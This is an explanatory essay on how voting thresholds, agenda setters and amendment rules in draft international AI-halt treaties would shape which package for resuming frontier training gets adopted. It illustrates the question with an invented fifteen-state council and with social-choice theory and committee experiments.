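# Who sets the agenda when states vote to resume frontier AI training

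## Why resuming training is a choice among packages

A halt on frontier AI training would be an international ban on using more than a set amount of computation to train an AI system. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers usually measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button", treats the total as a key determinant of what a model can do. No such ban is in force as of October 2026, but researchers have drafted several. Under most of these proposals, the restrictions would eventually end, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If the member states vote on how to end them, they will have to choose among many ways of resuming training, and the voting rules may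 matter as much as the states' opinions about AI.

### What a halt would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a full treaty text. The draft bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but not for smaller ones. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The ceiling is low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting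 with GPT-4.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If states capped only computation, models would therefore keep improving as algorithms and data got better.

Finke describes such an agreement as ending in steps. The members raise the cap once an agreed condition holds, and a high enough cap amounts to no agreement. Older treaties give little guidance on what the condition should be. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The members of an AI halt would probably have to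 write their own terms for resuming training.

### Cap, conditions and date

Those terms can vary in at least three ways. The compute cap, the largest training run allowed, can take any value. The conditions can differ in kind as well as degree. Finke's list includes approval by a council of experts, an absence of AI-related incidents and the creation of one global development project. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The date can also vary. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, extended by two years if the parties cannot agree on conditions. In Mint's opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who want to stop the production of training-capable chips argue that a pause could last a decade or more.

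A resumption package is one proposal that fixes all three together. Two governments may both want training to resume, yet each may prefer the halt to the other's package. For example, one might accept runs of 10^26 FLOP only if foreign inspectors can watch them, while the other might refuse any runs that foreign inspectors can watch. Both would vote yes on whether training should resume, but that vote would not decide which package to adopt.

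The terms of a package also depend on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals by type and examines the facility size at which each type stops working. The search for hidden data centres fails first. Satellites reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts, which can hold roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, so violations that need less computation are harder to catch. A low cap therefore can't be enforced without close inspection. Inspection also matters under a high cap, because the permitted runs may be more dangerous and a cautious state will want to see inside them. *AI breakout time* (2026), a LessWrong post that its author admits was written in haste, gives an example of one term offsetting another. A pause that permits a stronger model but limits each organisation to N chips might keep rule-breakers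 about as far from dangerous AI as a pause with a weaker model and 2N chips.

A cap permits more the later it starts, if algorithms keep improving. If research continues during the halt and the threefold yearly gain holds, a cap of C that takes effect after t years permits training that would take C × 3^t today. A cap of 10^25 FLOP starting in 24 months is then equivalent to a cap of 9 × 10^25 today, nearly as much as a cap of 10^26 starting at once. Restrictions on research would shrink this effect to the extent that they worked.

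### Packages as points in a space

Political scientists represent such packages as points in a space. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) describes the standard model. Each feature that can vary independently of the others is a dimension. Each state has an ideal point, the package it likes best, and in the simplest version it prefers whichever of two packages is closer to that point.

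Suppose packages differ only in their cap and start date, and a state's ideal is a cap of 10^25 FLOP starting in 12 months. Suppose also that a tenfold change in the cap matters as much to the state as a six-month change in the date, so each counts as one unit. If a package differs from the ideal by x units of cap and y units of date, its distance from the ideal is √(x² + y²). A cap of 10^26 in 12 months is 1 unit away, the same cap in 18 months is √2 (about 1.4) away, and a cap of 10^25 in 24 months is 2 away, so the state ranks them in that order. Another state with the same ideal may mind waiting less and count an 18-month change in the date as one unit. The third package is then only 0.67 away and becomes that state's first choice of the three.

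Distance measured this way cannot represent a demand such as "a higher cap only with stricter inspection". Miller also describes a looser assumption that allows such demands, under which a state's approval rises to a single peak along any straight line through the space and falls away on both sides. The packages that a state finds equally good then form a closed curve around its ideal point. This curve can be an oval tilted so that the state objects less to a higher cap when inspection also tightens.

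The status quo, meaning what stays in force if no proposal passes, is also a point in this space. Here it is the halt, which we can treat as a package whose start date is indefinitely far off. A package can defeat the halt in a straight vote only if enough states prefer it to the halt. Miller calls the set of packages that can do so the win set of the status quo, and it shrinks as the number of votes required rises. Every other package has a win set too. If a package's win set is empty, no other package can defeat it at that number of votes. The core is the set of all such unbeatable packages.

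If states voted only on the cap, the win set would lie on one side of the status quo, because there could never be enough states to raise the cap and also enough to lower it. With a second dimension, different winning coalitions can want to move policy in different directions, and the win set then splits into lobes, which Miller calls petals. The states' preferences alone may not determine which lobe the outcome comes from. Majorities can even cycle, so that one package beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

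### Thresholds, agenda setters and amendments

The threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. On a council of 15 states with one vote each, a simple majority is 8 votes and two thirds is 10. If the threshold is all 15, every state has a veto, meaning it can block any proposal alone.

The agenda setter is whoever decides which proposals come to a vote, and in what order. This may be a single state, a committee or an official. Gatekeeping is the power to keep a matter from coming to a vote at all. The agenda setter often has this power too, but a chair who must put every submitted package to a vote, and can choose only the order, sets the agenda and is not a gatekeeper.

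Under a closed rule, voters may only accept or reject a proposal, while under an open rule they may amend it before the final vote. Suppose a package with a high cap and weak audits reaches the floor. Under a closed rule, a state that wants training to resume but distrusts the audits must choose between the whole package and the halt. Under an open rule, it can propose replacing the audits with foreign inspectors and leave the rest unchanged.

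### A council of fifteen states

A small invented council shows how these rules work. It has fifteen member states with one vote each, like the executive council in If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, part of a draft treaty. Its blocs, packages and rankings are also invented and are not forecasts. The members form three blocs of five, and the states within each bloc agree. They choose among three packages and the halt.

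| Option | Compute cap | Conditions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^26 FLOP | National audits | In 6 months |
| B | 10^25 FLOP | International inspectors | In 6 months |
| C | 10^25 FLOP | International inspectors, shared access to compute | In 24 months |
| H | The halt stays in force | No change | None |

National audits mean that each government checks its own developers. The blocs rank the four options as follows.

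| Bloc of five states | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with leading developers | A | B | C | H |
| Security-first states | B | C | H | A |
| States without frontier developers | C | A | B | H |

The states with leading developers gain most from a high cap and an early start, and under A no foreigner inspects their laboratories. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs and internal messages. Sceptics reply that governments would refuse any check that leaked trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja answer that rival states can already steal most of those secrets. That might make B tolerable to these states, though not their first choice. They still rank B above C because it starts 18 months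 sooner and does not require them to share compute. They rank the halt last because they fear losing their lead. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), an AFP report, says US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks handing China a decisive edge.

Security-first states care most about what they can check for themselves. They rank A below the halt because its cap is ten times B's and each government would audit its own industry. One reason they might accept any resumption is that a halt can fail. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects among the threats to their own agreement, and a government with that worry may think modest training under inspection is safer than a long ban that others evade. They prefer B to C because shared access gives more states serious compute, and enforcement, as Koopmanschap and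 Barten point out, costs more as more actors become able to break the rules. Real governments have voiced part of this outlook. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders asked United Nations members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China were not among them.

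The five states without frontier developers want compute. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, which leaves very little for everyone else. These states rank C first because only C offers them a share, and they will wait 24 months for it. Between A and B, they prefer the one that allows stronger models, since they expect to buy the resulting services. They rank the halt, H, last because it brings them neither compute nor better services. This ranking is the most open to dispute of the three, because a halt also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead. A state that cared more about that gap than about better services could reasonably put H second. The example assumes that these states care more about the services.

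The rankings show the order of a state's preferences but not their strength. A government that barely prefers B to C looks the same in them as one that would give up a great deal to avoid C. The strength of a preference makes no difference when a chair counts votes, but it matters once states start to offer each other something in return for votes.

### Four views of what decides the outcome

Theorists and diplomats could give four different answers to the question of which package, if any, replaces the halt.

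On one view, the voting threshold matters more than who sets the agenda. If a proposal needs a large enough share of the votes, there is always some package that no other can dislodge, wherever the states' ideal points lie and whatever the order of the votes. Miller traces the general result to Joseph Greenberg, whose 1979 theorem ties the required share to the number of dimensions. Anyone who holds this view will fight over the threshold when the treaty is written and worry less about who chairs the council.

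Others hold that the proposer decides. Richard McKelvey concluded in 1976 that, where majorities cycle, an agenda setter who knows how everyone will vote could lead a majority from any starting point to any outcome by choosing the series of votes. Miller thinks this power is much more limited in practice than the theorem suggests. But if the proposer does decide, even in part, the same fifteen rankings should produce different packages under different chairs.

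A third camp focuses on the rules for amendments. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that procedure can make an outcome stable where majority rule alone would not. For instance, a council that votes on one dimension at a time can settle the cap, then the inspections, then the date, and reach a package that no single-issue amendment can defeat. The outcome then depends on which changes members may propose, and at what stage.

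The last view is that states decide the outcome by bargaining outside the vote, and the council ratifies what they have agreed. States have plenty to bargain with. Scher and colleagues expect access to AI infrastructure to draw governments into a halt, with sanctions for those who hold out. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements. If such offers and threats decide the outcome, a new threshold or a new chair would change what it takes to win each vote but might not change which package wins.

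## Who may propose and amend in the draft AI halt treaties

At the end of November 2026, there was still no international halt on frontier training, and governments had agreed only to much more limited measures. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) No written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments have also discussed an emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that it was not yet working in mid-November.

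United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with a decision to keep talking until 2028. Activists pointed out that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In these talks, which concerned weapons rather than training, majority support was not enough even to open negotiations.

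Six American firms signed a White House accord in September 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes it as four voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside assessment. None of them limits training. OpenAI did pause some training in August 2026, but it decided for itself when to restart.

The only voting rules we have are drafts. Writing them meant deciding who may propose a change to the halt, who may amend the proposal and who can block it.

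### One official proposes and fifteen states vote

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed voting rules. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty's drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

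The treaty would create an agency with three organs. Each member state has one vote in the Conference of the Parties. The Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto, and ten states that the Conference elects for two-year terms. The third organ is a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

Under Article III, the Secretariat, acting through the Director-General, may propose changes to technical definitions, to safeguards (the arrangements for monitoring and inspection), and to the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The Council then looks for consensus, with the Director-General's help. If it has found none after 24 hours, the members vote, and a majority of those present and voting accepts the change. The quorum is only two thirds, so if five members are absent, six votes instead of eight could be enough to raise the cap.

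Article III contains no procedure for Council members to propose their own changes or amend the Director-General's. The final vote therefore looks like one under a closed rule, although members can use the 24 hours to press for a different text. Suppose eight members want a higher cap and the Director-General refuses to propose one. They could try to replace the Director-General, but appointing or recalling one takes two thirds of the Council, so six states could block this. The eight might also argue that the Council's general power of oversight allows it to order a proposal, which Article III neither grants nor rules out.

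The Conference also needs the Council's recommendation to revise the treaty's annexes. These include Annex A, where the drafters intend to put the details of how the Council's fifteen seats are distributed. States outside the Council therefore could not change that distribution unless the Council recommended it.

Article XIV sets out a separate procedure for amending the main articles. Any party may propose an amendment, which goes forward if a third of the parties support considering it. All parties must then accept it, "with no negative votes". If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Parties that don't respond are then treated as consenting, which could matter a great deal in a treaty with well over a hundred members.

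The Council can also grant carve-outs, which exempt specific activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can permit training above the cap, but it needs a two-thirds vote, and the Director-General must consider the activity safe. Taken literally, these rules make it harder to exempt one medical model (ten votes) than to raise the cap for everybody (eight votes). This looks like an oversight, since raising the cap for everybody is riskier.

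The drafters made the cap easy to change because they consider their numbers best guesses that need more study. They add that such details might not belong in a treaty. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, left the specifics of inspection to separate arrangements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Two governments with a veto each

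Scher and colleagues' agreement of November 2025 instead has an Executive Council that acts by consensus and has two members at first, the United States and China. If the two cannot agree on a change, the existing rule stands. A Coalition Technical Body, also led by a Director-General, does the work of the Secretariat, and either government can veto its decisions. The Council may invite other states to join its debates but not to vote. It could admit new members, though each would also have a veto. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" these two countries.

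Parties outside the Council may recommend amendments through the Director-General, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. When the Council proposes an amendment, it circulates the text to every party with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. All parties may attend a review conference every three years. The conference assesses how the agreement is working, but Article XIV gives it no power to make changes.

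Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that the rules can adapt faster when fewer governments are needed to change them. They also gave the technical body its role so that it could decide quickly.

They required consensus for the opposite reason, to make the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits. They also worry that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions on the public, so they want a high bar for tightening the limits too. But if research continues despite the ban, the consensus rule favours governments that want more training. A fixed cap grows more permissive as algorithms improve, and any one of those governments could refuse to lower it.

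Some of the design comes from older treaties. Scher and colleagues note that no one has amended the NPT, and that its members have instead adapted it by consensus at review conferences every five years. Scher and colleagues chose a three-year interval for their draft because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a model for applying looser rules to technical changes than to amendments.

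If the Council raised the cap to 10^25 FLOP and changed nothing else, the American and Chinese governments could each still stop any large run in any member state. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the facility, and either inspector may refuse or demand modifications. The run may also use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. A package meant to remove the two governments' power to stop runs would have to rewrite Article IV as well.

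The table lists the rules in these two drafts and in an earlier one from 2023. "No rule" means the treaty text contains none on that point.

| Draft | Change | Who may start it | Who may alter its text | Who can block it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Cap, definitions, safeguards | Director-General | No rule for Council members | Half of those voting | Majority of Council members present and voting |
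| | Carve-out above the cap | No rule | No rule | Director-General, or more than a third of the Council | Two thirds of the Council |
| | Annexes | Council | No rule | Council, by withholding its recommendation | No rule for the Conference vote |
| | Main articles | Any party, if a third support considering it | No rule | Any party | All parties, with none against |
| Scher and colleagues | Cap, definitions, safeguards | Technical body | No rule | United States or China | Approval by both, or no veto from either |
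| | Carve-out above the cap | Technical body | No rule | Director-General, United States or China | No veto from either |
| | Main articles | Council; other parties may recommend | Council | United States or China | Both |
| Miotti | Cap | Yearly conference reviews it; a future agency adjusts it | Future agency | No rule | No rule |

### Emergency changes

Both 2025 drafts allow the Director-General to change the cap immediately when "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval. This power is probably meant for a sudden discovery that makes smaller training runs dangerous, requiring a lower cap before the Council can meet. But neither draft limits the Director-General to lowering the cap.

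A Director-General could have a reason to propose resuming training. Scher and colleagues foresee that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert superintelligence project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. A Director-General who believed such a project was close might argue that the members needed a stronger model for defence, and that waiting was more dangerous than resuming.

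If an emergency change raised the cap for thirty days, a developer could train a large model in that time. The drafts rate an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, about 7,800 of them could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, before the change expired. The developer would still have the model afterward, whereas a temporary reduction only delays work by a month. The danger is smaller under the agreement between the United States and China, because both governments' inspectors would still have to approve the run. Under the fifteen-member draft, approval comes from the agency that the Director-General heads. Adding a sentence that limits emergency changes to reductions would fix this in both drafts.

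The drafts also don't bar the Director-General from reissuing an emergency change on the thirty-first day. A determined Director-General might try this, and would probably succeed if six of the fifteen members approved.

### Approval first, or a veto afterwards

In the fifteen-member draft, an ordinary change to the cap takes effect only if the Council votes for it. Scher and colleagues' draft is less clear. Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes and all "proactive" Council decisions require consensus, which suggests that the US and Chinese governments must both approve a change first. Article XIV allows the technical body to change definitions and methods "subject to" the Council's veto. The drafters' notes describe rapid decisions subject to a possible veto, and MIRI summarises the arrangement similarly. On that reading, a change stands unless either government objects.

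The second reading fits more of the text, but the emergency power is evidence for the first. If the technical body could already put ordinary changes into effect on its own, subject only to a later veto, a special power to act immediately would add little.

Either government can stop a change under both rules, but the rules have different results when one government does nothing. A president who could not publicly endorse a higher cap for political reasons might be willing to let one pass without comment. That silence would keep the halt in place if changes needed approval first, but would end part of it if changes could only be vetoed afterwards. Article III also sets no deadline for a veto, so a government could strike down a higher cap months after developers had begun to rely on it.

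### Technical change or amendment

States could also dispute which procedure applies. Under both 2025 drafts, changes to definitions and methods follow the quick procedure, while "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose require an amendment. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP is clearly a technical change. Raising it to 10^26 would also change only one number, but it might effectively end the halt.

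Under the agreement between the United States and China, it hardly matters whether a change is classed as technical or fundamental, because the same two governments control both routes. Under the fifteen-member draft, the classification could determine whether a single party can block a rise in the cap, because eight Council members can adopt a technical change but any party to the treaty can stop a fundamental one. A party that objected could raise a dispute under Article XI, but the Council would then help settle whether it had exceeded its own powers.

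### Proposals that leave the vote for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban that also starts at 10^24 FLOP. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review that threshold. An international agency would adjust it, but the treaty obliges the parties only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency. The draft has no voting rule for the yearly conference or the agency, and no amendment procedure.

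Miotti's treaty includes a condition for ending the ban. Neither 2025 treaty text has one, though Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions in the paper that presents their agreement. Under Miotti's treaty, the agency may lift the moratorium if it acquires "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and used safely. The same agency would research how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own work. Miotti expected the cap to fall over time as algorithms improved, which may be why the treaty has only one sentence on lifting it.

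The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who use more than a certain amount of computation would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The organisation wants measures that governments can adopt immediately and a structure that can adapt to new research. The other three drafts ban training above the cap until someone acts to permit it. Under this treaty, supervised training would continue unless the institutes stopped it, so states that disagreed about the terms of a halt would be disagreeing about whether to start one.

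### How the three packages would fare

The rules in the 2025 drafts would apply very differently to the invented council's three packages. Package B raises the cap to 10^25 FLOP and relies on international inspectors, which the fifteen-member draft already provides. The Director-General could propose it as a technical change, and all three blocs prefer it to the halt.

Package A replaces the inspectors with national audits. But Article VII obliges every party to accept continuous on-site verification by the agency, so A would need an amendment, which any one of the five security-first states could block. Package C includes shared access to compute, which the Director-General's powers over definitions and safeguards do not cover, so C would probably need an amendment too. Every bloc prefers C to the halt, but a single state that preferred B could block C in order to get B. B would therefore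 be much the easiest to adopt, provided that the Director-General is willing to propose it and nobody succeeds in having a tenfold rise treated as fundamental.

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, only the United States and China vote. If both ranked package A first, as the bloc with leading developers does, they could amend the agreement to adopt it. The security-first states, which would rather keep the halt, could only recommend against the change. It is doubtful that the United States and China would choose A, however, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on doing its own checks on the other.

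## How majorities can cycle among packages

Suppose the invented council may vote on any of its three packages and adopts changes by a simple majority of 8 votes. A beats B by 10 votes to 5 because the states with leading developers and the states without frontier developers prefer A. B beats C by 10 to 5 because the states with leading developers and the security-first states prefer B. C beats A by 10 to 5 because the security-first states and the states without frontier developers prefer C. Whichever package the council adopts, 10 states would vote to replace it with another.

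Each bloc's ranking is fixed and consistent, but a different pair of blocs makes up the ten votes each time. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that "the majority" must be a single group only when there is one issue with two options. All three packages beat the halt, so it is not part of the cycle. Requiring 11 votes would break the cycle, because each of the three wins has exactly ten.

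### The order of the votes

English-speaking legislatures usually handle several options by voting on two of them, then putting the winner against the next, and so on. Suppose the chair puts B against C, the winner against A, and that winner against the halt, and every state votes sincerely, choosing the option it prefers in each vote. B beats C, A beats B, and A beats the halt by 10 to 5, so the council adopts A. The other two voting orders produce the other two packages.

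| First vote | Package that enters second | Winner if states vote sincerely | Winner if states look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against B | C | C | B |
| A against C | B | B | A |

Under sincere voting, the package that enters last always wins, because the first vote has already eliminated the only package that could beat it.

When A enters last, the security-first states help bring it about by voting for B in the first round, even though they rank A below the halt. If they look ahead, they can see that B would then lose to A, while C would beat it. Because they prefer C to A, they vote for C in the first round even though they like B better. Together with the states without frontier developers, they have ten votes, so C beats B. C then beats A by 10 to 5 and the halt by 15 to 0.

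Some theorists call this kind of vote a misrepresentation of preferences. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, disagrees, because voters care about final outcomes, not the current motion. He would rather call sincere voting "optimistic". For example, a security-first state that voted for B would have to hope B would survive the next round.

When every state looks ahead, the order still decides the result, but the winner is the package that can beat the one entered last. A chair who wanted A would therefore save A for last if states voted sincerely, but B if they looked ahead. A chair who could choose each pairing after seeing the previous result would have even more freedom. The states also need to know each other's rankings. If the security-first states wrongly believed that the states without frontier developers preferred B to A, they would vote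 for B in the first round and end up with A.

### One dimension and several

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the packages differ in only one respect and each state likes a package less the further it lies from the state's ideal in either direction. Suppose the council votes only on the compute cap, and the fifteen states are ranked by their ideal caps from lowest to highest. The eighth state and the seven below it would vote against any cap higher than the eighth state's ideal, and the eighth state and the seven above it would vote against any lower cap. The eighth state's ideal therefore gets at least 8 votes against any alternative, and it will win as long as somebody is allowed to propose it.

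Packages A, B and C cannot be placed on a line so that every state's approval rises to a single peak and falls on either side of it. On such a line, no state would rank the middle package last. But the states with leading developers rank C last, the security-first states rank A last, and the states without frontier developers rank B last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

With two or more dimensions, a package that no majority can defeat exists only by rare coincidence. Charles Plott worked out the condition in 1967. If the fifteen states all have different ideal points, the package must be one state's ideal, and the other fourteen must form seven pairs whose members sit directly opposite each other across it. No change can then please both members of a pair, so no change can win more than seven votes. If the states form three blocs of five with identical views inside each bloc,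 one bloc's ideal must lie exactly on the straight line between the other two. If it is even slightly off that line, every package can lose a majority vote to another.

Plott's condition identifies when an unbeatable package exists under simple majority voting, but it doesn't predict what a council will do without one. McKelvey's 1976 theorem shows that, in that case, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other.

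Suppose the three blocs' ideal points form a triangle with equal sides, and the council starts with the package at its centre. Two blocs would like to move towards the side that joins their ideal points. If the chair offers them only one alternative, they will accept a package beyond that side, as long as it is slightly closer to the side than the centre is. All fifteen states would prefer a package on the side itself to the one that ten of them have just voted for. More votes of this kind take the council further out. Once it is far enough out, a majority will prefer any package much nearer the centre to the current one, so the chair can bring the council back in a single vote to the package the chair wanted from the start.

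Besides knowing how every state will vote, the chair must be free to propose any package and hold any number of votes. The states must vote sincerely every time. McKelvey's first proof also assumed that each state prefers the closer of two packages, but by 1979 he had extended the result to much more general preferences. The theorem shows only that a route exists, not that a chair will find it or that a council without such a chair will keep moving from package to package. States that look ahead may refuse to follow the route, as the security-first states did when they voted for C.

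### Why outcomes may stay near the centre

The main reply to McKelvey is that real majorities seem to stay near the middle of their members' views, and Miller explains why with a circle called the yolk. A median line is a straight line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. If all the median lines crossed at one point, the package at that point would be unbeatable. Usually they don't, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses them all. Its centre is the council's closest equivalent to a median, and its radius measures how far the council is from having an unbeatable package.

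A package always loses to another that is more than two yolk radii closer to the yolk's centre, so one vote can move the council outwards by at most two radii. If the yolk is small, reaching an extreme package takes many votes, and the route jumps back and forth across the space. Grofman doubts that any sane group would spend so long voting. Anyone who noticed the drift could also propose a central package again.

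The yolk tends to be smaller when there are more voters. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, compare simulations that scatter ideal points at random over a square 10 units wide. The average radius is 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75, and about 0.175 with 700 to 1,000. In small groups, the radius also varies widely between random samples.

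A related idea is the uncovered set, which Miller proposed in 1980. One package covers another if it beats that package and also beats everything that package can beat. The uncovered set consists of the packages that no other package covers. Each can defeat any rival either directly or in two votes, by way of a third package. According to Miller, theorists have found that several quite different processes lead to this set, including strategic voting on amendments and the free formation of coalitions. McKelvey showed in 1986 that the set lies within four radii of the yolk's centre, and Miller's calculations usually put its edge at 2 to 2.5 radii. With 25 voters and an average yolk, that is 1.3 to 1.7 units from the centre of the 10-unit square.

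These limits would be much less helpful on the invented council. When three equal blocs have ideals at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and each bloc's ideal lies two radii from the circle's centre. A limit of four radii therefore includes every bloc's ideal. The uncovered set is no more selective among the council's four options, since it rules out the halt but leaves A, B and C.

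Fifteen states with fifteen different views would probably have a smaller yolk than three blocs of five. Miller warns that clustering can enlarge the yolk even in a large body. In his example, which resembles the modern US House of Representatives, 435 voters form two clusters of 218 and 217. The yolk is much larger than it would be if the voters were scattered evenly, and it lies against the larger cluster. If one voter changed sides, the yolk would jump to the other cluster. A council split into camps of eight and seven might be equally sensitive to the loss of one state.

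### How often cycles appear

Grofman thinks that theorists have exaggerated how common cycles are. Early estimates assumed that every ranking of the options was equally likely, and fairly small departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. He and Scott Feld also examined ballots from elections in which voters ranked the candidates. In every one, some candidate would have beaten each of the others one-on-one. Two thirds of the elections had no cycles at all. In the worst case, only 2 percent of the possible sets of three candidates formed a cycle.

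Ranked ballots are better evidence on this question than voting records, which can fail to show a cycle. When the council votes sincerely and A enters last, it compares B with C, A with B, and A with the halt, but never C with A. The minutes would show A winning twice, but not that ten states preferred C to A. Grofman accepts that some cycles go unseen in this way. But his ballots came from elections among candidates, and governments choosing treaty terms may disagree in more complicated ways.

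He also describes a case where he would expect a cycle. An academic department can approve a controversial measure, reject it or leave the decision to the dean. One group wants approval most and would rather trust the dean than see the measure rejected. A second group wants to leave the decision to the dean to avoid the blame, and its second choice is rejection. The third group wants rejection most but would rather approve the measure than give the dean more power. If no group has a majority, the three options form a cycle. A council that could raise the cap, keep it or leave the decision to its Director-General would face a similar choice.

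A tendency to favor the status quo can keep a cycle from having much effect. Grofman argues that many voters give the status quo the benefit of the doubt, because they know what it is like and can't be sure how a replacement would turn out. If enough members do this, even a little, a centrally placed package becomes very hard to replace. On the council, this tendency would protect the halt at first, and then the first resumption package to pass. That gives states a reason to care a great deal about which package passes first.

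### What committees did in the laboratory

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested whether real people behave as the theory predicts. As Palfrey (2014) describes the design in *Experiments in Political Economy*, 65 committees of five people each had to choose a point on a two-dimensional grid on a blackboard. The experimenters paid each member according to how well the final point matched a personal target, and members could not tell each other how much they stood to earn. Each committee started from a point that paid everyone badly, much as the council might start from a halt that most members want to leave. Any member could propose a new point, and a majority could adopt it. This continued until a majority voted to stop.

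In 50 of the committees, Fiorina and Plott arranged the targets so that one point was unbeatable. Only ten of these committees chose exactly that point, but the others tended to finish near it. In one series, the unbeatable point was (61, 69) and the average outcome was (60, 72). Of the 16 theories Fiorina and Plott compared, the one that predicted the unbeatable point performed best. For the remaining 15 committees, they moved one member's target a short distance so that no point was unbeatable. The outcomes still clustered in much the same way, whereas they should have scattered if the absence of an unbeatable point made majorities chaotic.

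In *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, Hersch and Houser quote Fiorina and Plott's admission that they had expected the formal models to fail. Fiorina and Plott's result is strong evidence against the idea that anything can happen as soon as Plott's symmetry breaks. It is weaker evidence about a council of three distant blocs, because a small change to one target leaves the yolk small, and because the members in the experiment made a single decision and could not meet outside the session.

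Small changes in procedure could also matter. Another team ended its sessions as soon as one motion had defeated five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed the outcome in 17 of their first 40 committees if members had otherwise behaved the same way.

Palfrey reports that Plott later obtained similar results with committees of 23 to 45 members. But when Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave small committees a choice in which the unbeatable option differed from the one that treated everybody reasonably well, the committees chose the fair option eight times out of ten. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein offered a different explanation, that people don't bother to vote for a change that gains them very little. Under either explanation, the outcome depended on how strongly members preferred one option to another, as well as on how they ranked them.

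William Bianco and colleagues re-examined the older experiments in 2006 and found that a large percentage of the outcomes fell inside the uncovered set. Palfrey is not very impressed. When there is no unbeatable point, the uncovered set often includes much of the range that any sensible committee would consider, so an outcome inside it is not very surprising.

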